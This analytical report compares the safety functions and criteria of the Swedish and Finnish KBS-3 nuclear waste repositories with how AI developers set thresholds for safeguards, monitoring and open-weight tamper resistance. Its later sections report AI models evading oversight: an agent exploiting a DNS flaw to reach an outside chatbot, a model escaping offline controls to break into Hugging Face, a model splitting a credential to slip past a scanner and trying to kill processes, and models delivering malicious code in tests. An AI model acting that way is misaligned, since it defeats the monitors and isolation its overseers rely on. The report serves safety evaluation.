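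The table supports SKB's claim about completeness, since none of the five concerns calls for a new safety function. It also shows that the indicators can be incomplete even when the list of functions is complete. SR-Site relies on the copper being able to deform without tearing, but its only criterion for the copper is a thickness above zero. A shell five centimetres thick would meet that criterion even if it were too brittle. Monitoring embrittlement would require another indicator, such as how far a sample stretches before it breaks or how much hydrogen it contains.

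SKB's process catalogue already included at least one item on the court's list, stress corrosion cracking, which SKB had judged insignificant. The disagreement over cracking was about that judgement, so a longer catalogue would not have resolved it.

SSM and the court also differed on how much SKB had to prove, and when. SSM asked whether SKB could be expected to meet the requirements by the later licensing steps, when it would have to submit more detailed safety reports. The court wanted the evidence before the government decided whether to allow the repository. Both positions are reasonable, because SKB can answer some questions only by excavating or by making canisters on an industrial scale, but each approval makes a project harder to stop.

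### From SKB's supplement to the government's decision

SKB replied in April 2019 with a supplement on all five questions. It argued that too little sulphide would reach the copper to sustain deep pits or cracks, that the copper would take up too little hydrogen to become brittle, and that the thick iron and copper would absorb most of the radiation before it reached the canister's surface. Later that year, SSM told the government that the supplement supported its earlier recommendation.

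In 2019 SKB also dug up two heated copper tubes that had spent 20 years in bentonite at Äspö. Critics saw their corrosion as a sign that copper would not last. SKB attributed it to oxygen trapped during installation, which would have corroded the copper early and then run out. It is hard to tell from one inspection after 20 years whether the copper corroded quickly and soon stopped or corroded slowly the whole time. Digging up several identical samples at different times would be more informative.

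The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, a group of researchers that advises the government, had followed the dispute for years. It held a scientific workshop on copper corrosion in 2009 and continued to call for research on the canister while SKB's application was under review.

The government sided with SSM when it licensed the repository in January 2022, and it left the remaining questions to SSM's stepwise review. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, SKB needs SSM's approval before construction, test operation and routine operation. The government could therefore license the repository without declaring the scientific dispute over, but it had to accept that the uncertainties were small enough to proceed.

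Research since then has concentrated on sulphide, which everyone agrees corrodes copper. Jinshan Pan and colleagues at KTH, for example, have studied how sulphur and other substances penetrate copper in simulated groundwater. This matters for the criterion because damage along the boundaries between metal grains could go deeper than the visible loss of copper suggests. Experiments lasting a few months cannot show whether such damage would continue at the much lower sulphide supply expected behind intact clay.

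### What the international reviewers thought of the scheme

The specialists convened by the Nuclear Energy Agency spent about a year on their review, sent SKB three rounds of written questions and questioned its staff in December 2011. They concluded that SR-Site was "sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand". They did not check calculations and individual parameter values in detail, so their conclusion is better evidence about SKB's methods than about any one number. They left SSM to judge compliance with Swedish rules.

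The reviewers found the links between processes, safety functions and scenarios well described and apparently sound. They called the functions of the buffer and the backfill "pertinent and complete" and approved of how SKB had checked that its design requirements covered every function. They also liked the calculations in which SKB removes whole barriers, but warned that anyone using them must understand their limits.

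Their main suggestion for the scheme itself was to add intermediate-level functions, independent of any particular part or process. One might be "keep flowing water away from the copper", to which the buffer, backfill and rock would all contribute. This could make it easier to see how one part compensates for another. SKB's charts assign each function to one part, so an analyst has to work out these connections separately.

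The reviewers thought some of SKB's limits were too cautious. They recommended adjusting the canister's design load to reflect its demonstrated strength, and they suspected that the whole repository might be "overdesigned".

SKB generally chose values at or near the unfavourable end of what it thought possible. This guards against underestimating the dose, but it can also make it harder to see which processes matter. For example, if SKB exaggerated clay erosion tenfold and corrosion only twofold, erosion would seem more important than it is, and researchers might spend their time on the wrong problem. The reviewers therefore wanted SKB to discuss how best estimates would change its understanding of the repository, as well as the doses.

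They also listed subjects on which SKB needed better evidence. Several of them bear directly on the criteria:

- how the buffer erodes, and how dilute the groundwater could become after an ice age
- how often large earthquakes occur, and what forces they would put on the canister
- how sensitive the results are to the flow model and the sulphide concentration
- how commercial bentonites differ in sealing, in resistance to piping and in the release of colloids

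The reviewers did not think all these gaps threatened the conclusion. They judged, for instance, that uncertainty about the fracture network was unlikely to affect compliance with the risk limit, even though it affects how many canisters corrode through. Some of the missing data, such as the highest credible sulphide concentrations, will have to be collected underground.

### What SSM's reviewers questioned

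SSM had wanted safety functions since SR-Can, so it did not need to debate the idea in its licensing review. Many of the open questions that Strömberg and Dverstorp described in 2014 concerned the relationship between functions or between two definitions of failure.

Among other things, reviewers asked whether a copper shell that is nearly corroded through could still withstand high pressure, and whether the pressure criterion should prevent local damage or only the collapse of the whole canister.

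These questions did not lead SSM to reject the criteria. They gave SKB specific things to demonstrate.

### What Finland's rules require

Swedish rules on long-term safety are mostly general. As the Nuclear Energy Agency notes, they include requirements on barrier functions, but SKB chose its own indicators and criteria. STUK's rules are more specific and make performance targets a formal part of the safety case.

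The rules require several barriers that complement one another. The repository must still be safe if one safety function falls short or the bedrock changes in a foreseeable way. For long-lived waste, the engineered barriers must effectively prevent releases into the rock for at least several thousand years.

Under STUK's Guide YVL D.5, Posiva must base its performance targets for the safety functions on good scientific knowledge and expert judgement. It must also consider the changes that could affect the repository in each period, so a target reasonable for the next thousand years may need more support for an ice age.

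The targets also determine how Posiva builds its scenarios:

| Scenario | What Posiva must assume |
|---|---|
| Base scenario | The safety functions meet their targets, apart from incidental deviations |
| Variant scenarios | One function performs worse than its target, or several do so together |
| Disturbance scenarios | An unlikely event damages the repository |

A Finnish rule requires the company to analyse the consequences of a missed target. SKB does much the same in Sweden, but adopted the practice as its own method. The requirement to examine combined losses is valuable for KBS-3 because the loss of clay from one hole can weaken several functions at once.

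Posiva sets its own targets, so it could in principle choose lenient ones that are easy to meet. STUK therefore has to review the reasons for each target as well as the evidence that the repository will meet it.

### STUK's review before construction

Posiva applied for a construction licence in December 2012. Its safety case had to show that the repository would meet the radiation limits and that the method and site were suitable. STUK used outside experts to support its review. *Loppusijoituspaikka ja maanalainen rakennelma* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2015) brought together the assessments of the site and the underground works, including groundwater chemistry, rock mechanics and fractures.

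According to *Finland*, a notice from the Swiss waste disposal organisation Nagra, STUK concluded that operational and long-term safety were both good enough for a construction licence and that Posiva met all the legal requirements. The approval came with further requirements, and STUK published the background to them along with many inspection observations. The government granted the construction licence in November 2015.

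At that stage STUK had to be satisfied that Posiva could build a safe repository. For the operating licence, Posiva also had to show that the parts it would install, including the clay it had bought, would perform as assumed in the safety case.

### The replaced clay and the delays of 2025

STUK's January 2025 press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility*, attributed part of the delay to gaps and inconsistencies in Posiva's documents. Posiva had also made technical changes to the disposal system. It had to describe even the smallest in detail, and STUK had to assess how each would affect long-term safety.

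In late 2025 the ministry extended STUK's deadline for the third time. STUK said it had found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. STUK singled out the clay. Posiva had replaced the material in its original plans and had not finished demonstrating how the new one would perform.

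Posiva could not simply reuse its old figures, because the right density differs from one bentonite to another. The performance targets give Posiva a list of properties to test in the new clay. Laboratory tests can establish most of those properties soon after the clay is saturated. Posiva also has to predict how the clay will erode, react with minerals and respond to changing groundwater over many thousands of years, and results from the old clay may not apply to the new one.

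### STUK's approval in August 2026

World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports that by 4 August 2026 STUK had found that Posiva's facility met the requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree. STUK assessed safety during operation, long-term safety and the readiness of Posiva's organisation. On long-term safety, it examined how the barriers and their surroundings would develop, and how the repository would prevent and slow the release of radioactive material.

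The approval means that STUK no longer considered the clay an obstacle to the licence. It does not mean that STUK considered the safety case finished. It proposed conditions under which Posiva would have to

- carry out its first periodic safety assessment within ten years of receiving the licence, earlier than it otherwise would have
- update the long-term safety case after disposal has begun
- add to some of its plans for the disposal system
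- submit detailed plans and a safety case for a waste disposal space before starting to build it, as Lohi (2026), in *STUK puoltaa käyttölupaa ydinjätteen loppusijoitukselle Olkiluotoon*, reported for the Finnish news agency STT.

STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said that operation would provide the first experience of how the plans and systems work in practice, and that Posiva must learn from it. Posiva can learn this way about the parts of the scheme that depend on workmanship. After a few hundred canisters, it will know how much the density of its installed buffers varies and how many deposition holes it has to reject, and it can compare both with the safety case's assumptions. For slow processes such as corrosion and erosion, the updated safety case will depend on new research.

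World Nuclear News reports that the licence also requires Posiva to specify and store the data essential to disposal, so that the state can use them after closure. If a researcher later finds a problem with a batch of clay or copper, those records could show which holes contain that batch.

### Did the scheme help reviewers find the disagreement?

The safety functions helped most when a dispute concerned one barrier. The environmental court could accept much of SKB's case and ask all five of its questions about the canister. SKB could answer each question by estimating how much copper would be lost or how much hydrogen the metal would absorb. If SKB had presented only a total dose, a critic who doubted the copper would have had to dispute the whole result or search the model for the relevant assumption.

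The scheme also let reviewers agree on a process's importance even when they disagreed about the process itself. The Nuclear Energy Agency's specialists wanted a better understanding of clay erosion, for example, but SKB had shown that even losing the protection in every deposition hole would not greatly increase the number of corroded canisters.

The safety functions were less useful for problems that involve more than one function. Brittle copper, for example, is a corrosion problem, but it becomes a mechanical problem if the rock slips. Reviewers found such cases through their knowledge of metals and because people outside SKB had kept raising the question for years, not by using the criteria. A regulator who checked only whether each indicator met its limit would probably have missed them.

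Some of the reviewers' concerns were about problems that no safety function indicator measures. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that SKB's control of data and documents fell below the standard of some other national programmes, which could lead to copying errors or the use of outdated values. In January 2025 STUK warned that schedule pressure might cause Posiva to proceed before it had fully taken the nuclear sector's requirements into account, and it increased its supervision. Either problem could undermine the evidence for every barrier.

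## Do AI safety cases already tie safeguards to indicators and thresholds?

An AI safety case is an argument that a model and its safeguards pose an acceptably low risk in the setting where people will use the model. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as test results, expert judgement and rules it has promised to follow.

Most developers rely on several layers of safeguards to prevent harm. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, block harmful answers with a second program called a classifier, and monitor what the model does. But the thresholds AI companies are best known for apply to the model's abilities, not to how well these safeguards work.

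### Two kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

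A safeguard threshold sets how well a safeguard must work, for example the largest share of harmful requests that may get past a classifier. Only safeguard thresholds resemble KBS-3 criteria. A capability threshold is more like a rule that hotter fuel needs more space between canisters. Developers can use it to decide when to add protection, but not to judge whether the protection is good enough.

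OpenAI settles that second question by judgement. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The standard is that risk be "sufficiently minimized", where KBS-3 would use a number.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written about AI that automates research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

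### Pairing capability with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking thresholds for risk to thresholds for safeguards. The framework starts from a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Key risk indicators measure the danger, mainly through what the model can do, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator must meet its own.

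Any two of the three values determine the third. In a very simple model, the number of successful attacks a year is

a · p · s

where *a* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model helps, and *s* is the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, *p* is 5 percent, and the tolerance is one success in a hundred years. The safeguards may then fail in at most 1 percent of attempts. If a better model raises *p* to 10 percent, they may fail in only 0.5 percent, so a safeguard that was good enough for the old model might not be for the new one.

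In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer must maintain "security level 3" if its model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The security level measures how hard the model is to steal. The requirement is meant to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

They suggest indicators for three types of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Possible indicator |
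|---|---|
| Security against theft or escape of the model | A security level, which outside auditors verify |
| Measures that apply while people use the model | Score on a test of jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions), or the number of jailbroken interactions a month |
| Positive evidence that a capable model will not cause harm | Share of the network's components that researchers can reverse engineer accurately enough |

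To set the thresholds, experts divide a possible attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. For example, they might identify a hacking task that, if a model could do it, would raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Success at that task would then be a capability threshold. The safeguard threshold follows from how much of the remaining risk the developer has to remove.

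If the safeguards cannot meet their threshold, development stops until they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes the same commitment among its standards for judging companies' safety policies. It also recommends safety margins, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

The logic is sound, but most of the numbers are missing. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to connect a test score to a quantity of risk. They also note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks and so, in practice, mostly have to limit what the model can do.

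A control threshold can express the combined effect of several safeguards as a single number, which is easy to compare with the risk tolerance. But as with SKB's total dose, a developer can't tell from that number which safeguard to improve and still has to examine each one.

### How long does it take to get past the safeguards?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out one argument in more detail. Its hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000 to spend.

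The developer trains the assistant to refuse such requests and runs classifiers on the requests and the answers. It also verifies users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates its defences daily.

The indicator is the time it takes to evade these safeguards. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards. For each member of the team, this gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

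The developer tests the contribution of account bans separately from that of the other layers, but the main test still measures refusals and classifiers together. In the main test, red team members keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get around the identity checks to determine how large that penalty should be.

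To turn evasion time into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with the assistant and without it. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which must stay below a threshold, *T*.

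Safeguards reduce the risk by making the work take longer:

time needed = r / Q + E(r)

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many a novice could make each day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them.

This example uses invented figures. A novice needs 300 answers and could get 10 a day without safeguards, so the project would take 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days. There are 10 attempts a year, and a fifth of the novices who finish succeed. If 40 percent would persist for 30 days but only 5 percent for 90, the safeguards cut expected successes from 0.8 to 0.1 a year. If 0.05 a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant adds the other 0.05.

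*T* limits the added risk, but a developer could work backwards from it to a minimum evasion time for the safeguards. In this example, if the assistant may add at most 0.1 successes a year, the total may reach 0.15. Evading the safeguards must then take long enough that no more than 7.5 percent of novices would persist. SKB similarly works back from hydraulic conductivity to a mass of clay.

The red team keeps working after release because new jailbreaks can appear at any time. It may buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

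Clymer and colleagues tested that one-month deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. In their example, the deadline was short enough because novices still needed time to carry out their plans, so the risk took three months to exceed the threshold. One month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave that problem open.

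They describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can measure how long a red team takes to evade the safeguards, but has to rely on experts to estimate how many novices would attempt an attack and how patient they would be. The model will raise false alarms if the experts are too cautious, and may make an unsafe assistant look fit for release if they underestimate the novices. The evasion time is useful even without the rest of the model, for instance to tell whether an update has strengthened or weakened the safeguards.

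### OpenAI's 35 seconds

Companies have published fewer numbers for safeguards than these proposals call for. One of the clearest numbers accompanied OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which explains how the company protects its most advanced models from training to release.

OpenAI's document describes four layers of safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They are alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), isolation from other systems, classifiers and other blocks, and monitoring with a human response. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment and classifiers matter more once staff, and later the public, use the model. A safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before staff use begins and again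 before public use.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down.

The 35-second delay resembles an indicator, since it measures how well a safeguard works. But it arises because the system stores the result of a permission check for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. To set a limit of the KBS-3 kind, engineers would estimate how much damage a model could do in a given time and require a halt before that time has passed.

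The figure also covers only the last step of a response. On 20 September, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was working on a training exercise that involved searching for information. It exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that. The whole response took up to

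15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes

A faster halt would do little to shorten the time people need to understand what they are looking at. The time from the first unwanted action to the halt would be a better indicator for monitoring and response as a whole.

In response to the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

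A stricter isolation rule now forbids frontier models in training from reaching the internet at all, and the work stops automatically if the monitor detects that one has. SKB similarly requires that the groundwater contain no dissolved oxygen, so in neither case does anyone have to work out an acceptable amount. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

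However, the rule works only if someone notices the breach. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a research model got past the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How much do the monitors catch?

OpenAI monitors all output from its frontier models during research and internal use. Full coverage is a clear standard, but a monitor that checks all output can still miss important problems.

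OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work on its own for long periods sometimes got round restrictions while staff were using it. In one case, a scanner blocked the model for using a login credential. It then split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them later, so that the scanner would not recognise the credential.

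OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

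Testing a monitor on real failures is a good method, because invented ones may be easier to spot. But OpenAI gave no detection rate, and a small set could not establish one precisely. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent cases, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 cases, that is about 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would require about 300 cases in which the monitor made no errors. Even then, the result would apply only to failures similar to those in the test.

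OpenAI does not present its current documents as finished safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

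OpenAI has also proposed that competing developers agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding those limits. It wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer could pass.

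### What the law has added

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces risks under the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on transparency in frontier AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight.

When OpenAI published the framework, it listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation among the risks covered, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal requirements therefore do not seem to have replaced "sufficiently minimized" with a number, but they make the company explain its process publicly.

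### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight claims. Some are about the model, for example that it probably lacks strong abilities to act covertly, and others are about safeguards, including monitoring, isolation and the review of code changes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that this argument is more formal than the report's treatment of automated research or of chemical and biological weapons.

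Anthropic expresses the claims as likelihoods in words. It considers a model "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and has gone unnoticed. If one did, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Such words reflect how little anyone knows, but they are hard to combine. One reader might take them to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards fail, which gives 0.2 percent overall. Another might read them as 5 and 40 percent, which gives 2 percent. The second reader's estimate is ten times as high, although both readers accept the same claims.

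The wording also makes it hard to follow changes over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk low. The risk had evidently gone up, but readers can't tell from these ratings whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public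 version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR did not test the safeguards itself, so the review is an informed opinion on the argument. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The opinion still matters a great deal, because if a model is safe mainly because it can't cause a catastrophe, the argument for its safety weakens as models improve. Safeguards would then have to make up the difference, and nobody has shown that they can. The equivalent in KBS-3 would be for SKB to argue that the fuel was not dangerous enough to hurt anyone and put off deciding how thick the copper should be.

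Anthropic could set a threshold for monitoring by stating how often its monitors must catch a dangerous action for the risk to stay low even if a model had strong covert abilities. Reviewers could then dispute the required rate or the measured one instead of the meaning of "likely".

### Which layers have an indicator or a threshold?

The table combines the two proposals with what OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

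| Safeguard layer | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Time needed to evade them (Clymer and colleagues), jailbreak score or frequency (Campos and colleagues) | None for the layer itself, only a limit on the added risk |
| Account bans | Time that a ban adds to evasion (Clymer and colleagues) | Covered by the same limit on added risk |
| Protection against theft | Security level (Campos and colleagues) | Level 3, in a fictional example |
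| Isolation during training | Contact with the internet (OpenAI) | No contact |
| Monitoring: coverage | Share of output monitored (OpenAI) | All research and internal use of frontier models |
| Monitoring: detection | Unwanted actions caught when incidents are replayed, reported in words (OpenAI) | None |
| Halting a model | Time from decision to halt (OpenAI) | 35 seconds, set by the system's own delay |
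| Alignment training | Results of alignment tests (OpenAI, Anthropic) | None in numbers |
| Investigation of misuse after release | None | None |

The firmest limits apply to plain facts an engineer can state, such as whether a model has reached the internet or how quickly a server stops. Refusals, classifiers and monitors have to work against a person or model trying to get past them, and the companies have not set comparable limits for these safeguards. Clymer and colleagues come closest to showing how to derive such a limit from the total risk, but the developer, assistant and red team in their example are all hypothetical.

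## Would the KBS-3 scheme work for an AI model?

The safety functions would transfer fairly easily to an AI model, but most of the numerical criteria would not, because nobody can yet calculate how much harm follows from a given test result. Filling in a table of functions and criteria shows where the gaps are. No developer or regulator appears to have published such a table modelled on a repository, so the two below are only illustrations and are not suitable for use as a standard.

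They cover two cases. In the first, the developer serves the model from computers it controls, so it can change the safeguards, ban users or switch the model off. In the second, the developer releases the weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone can download, run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

Repository safety has a similar division. Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, explains in *A deep geological repository requires planning for two types of safety* that it must demonstrate safety during operation and safety after closure separately. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) defines a post-closure safety case as one that holds "beyond the time when active control of the facility can be relied on". For released model weights, active control can't be relied on from the day of release.

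### A model that the developer serves

Most entries in the first table come from the proposals and company practice described in the previous section. The row on alignment training uses a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and two other models never did.

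| Layer | Function | Candidate indicator | Candidate criterion | When to measure it | What a breach would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, classifiers and account bans | Make harmful help slow to obtain | Time that the fastest red team member needs to evade them | Long enough to keep the added risk below the developer's limit | Before release, then continuously | A new risk estimate, then repairs or restricted access within a month |
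| Alignment training | Keep the model from attempting harmful actions | Share of realistic exercises in which it attempts one | None yet, because a low rate can have several explanations | Before each new version goes into use | A study of the model's reasoning, and stricter isolation meanwhile |
| Isolation during training | Keep the model away from outside systems | Contact with the internet | No contact | Continuously | A halt and a search for the route |
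| Monitoring | Notice harmful actions | Share of replayed incidents detected, for the worst type of incident | At least 99 percent | Before each new version goes into use, and after every incident | Analysis of the misses, with more human review |
| Response | Stop an action before it does serious damage | Time from the first unwanted action to the halt | Shorter than the model needs to do serious damage | In drills and real incidents | Limits on what the model may do unsupervised |
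| Protection against theft | Keep the weights from getting out | Security level | High enough for the model's abilities | In outside audits | An assessment of the model as if its weights were public |

The 99 percent is a placeholder. The criterion for response has no number because it depends on how fast a particular model could do damage.

Still, the developer can measure all these indicators while people are using the model and repair a layer that turns out to be weak. SKB can do neither once clay surrounds a canister.

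### A model that anyone can download

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders check the developer's claims and lets a hospital run the model without sending patient data elsewhere. But the developer can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or repair the released copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore want the capability levels that trigger action to be lower for released models than for those the developer hosts. They note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to released weights.

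The question is urgent because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

A user who has a model's weights can retrain it, meaning train it further on data they choose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added at the end of training consistently fail within several hundred steps of such retraining. They tried leaving the dangerous knowledge out from the start, using a list of keywords to remove 8 to 9 percent of the documents from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights). The resulting model had much less knowledge of biology relevant to weapons and, as far as they could measure, was otherwise unaffected. It resisted retraining on such material for up to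 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments).

Ten thousand steps is a weaker barrier than it sounds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at less than $100 for someone who already has the data and the skill.

They also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected the rest. Retraining the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. The cost rose with the size of the model. If it kept rising in proportion, which is far from certain, retraining a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000. That is more than the $30,000 available to the novice in the safety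 case by Clymer and colleagues, but little for an organised group.

Other results suggest that developers can do better.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing their most thorough filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning.
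- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during training as well as filtering it out. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in. Restoring it in a model with 1 billion parameters took more than 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone.

But a twentyfold increase would turn $100 into only $2,000. The studies also disagree about how durability changes with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

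Measured resistance to retraining can also change when a model's answers do not. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rewrote the models of O'Brien and colleagues in a mathematically equivalent form. The rewritten models gave the same answers but learned at a different speed. After a short retraining, the filtered model answered 69.3 percent of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5 percent without the rewriting. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent. By rewriting the unfiltered model instead, they could make it look more resistant than the filtered one.

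The paper's runs lasted only 293 steps, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000. But the paper also proves, with a constructed example, that a model can contain none of the unwanted information and still learn it in one step. SKB has a milder version of this problem with its clay, since density indicates pore size only for a particular bentonite.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it lacks if a user or a search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues prevented this with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material. But circuit breaking on its own soon lost its effect, even when they retrained the model on harmless encyclopedia text. No combination of defences they tried withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied information.

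| Layer | Function | Candidate indicator | Candidate criterion | When to measure it | What a breach would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | Keep even an unprotected copy from adding much risk | Test results after the developer has removed the safeguards and retrained the model for misuse | Added risk below the limit | Before release | No release, or serving the model instead |
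| Filtering of training data | Keep dangerous knowledge out | Cost of the cheapest known way to restore it | Beyond the means of likely misusers for as long as the knowledge is dangerous | Before release, and by outsiders afterwards | Before release, more filtering or no release. Afterwards, a warning and stronger defences elsewhere |
| Circuit breaking | Keep the model from using dangerous information that someone supplies | Accuracy on questions that come with the answer, after retraining | No better than guessing, which no tested model achieved | Before release | No credit for this layer in the safety case |
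| Refusal training | Deter casual misuse | Retraining steps that it survives | None, since published techniques last several hundred at most | Before release | No credit against a determined misuser |
| A classifier supplied with the model | Block harmful answers | None | None, because the user can leave it out | – | – |
| Defences outside the model | Limit the damage | Time needed to repair vulnerable software or detect an outbreak | Shorter than an attack takes | Before and after release | A later release, or faster repairs |

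The first row matters most, much as containment does in KBS-3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an assessment of this kind, in which OpenAI examined its gpt-oss-120b model for resistance to tampering before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models. Other released models did about as well.

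That last comparison can support a release, since a new model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already public. But if every developer compares its model with another developer's latest release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without anyone breaching a criterion. A fixed limit, such as the one SSM sets for the Swedish repository, avoids this.

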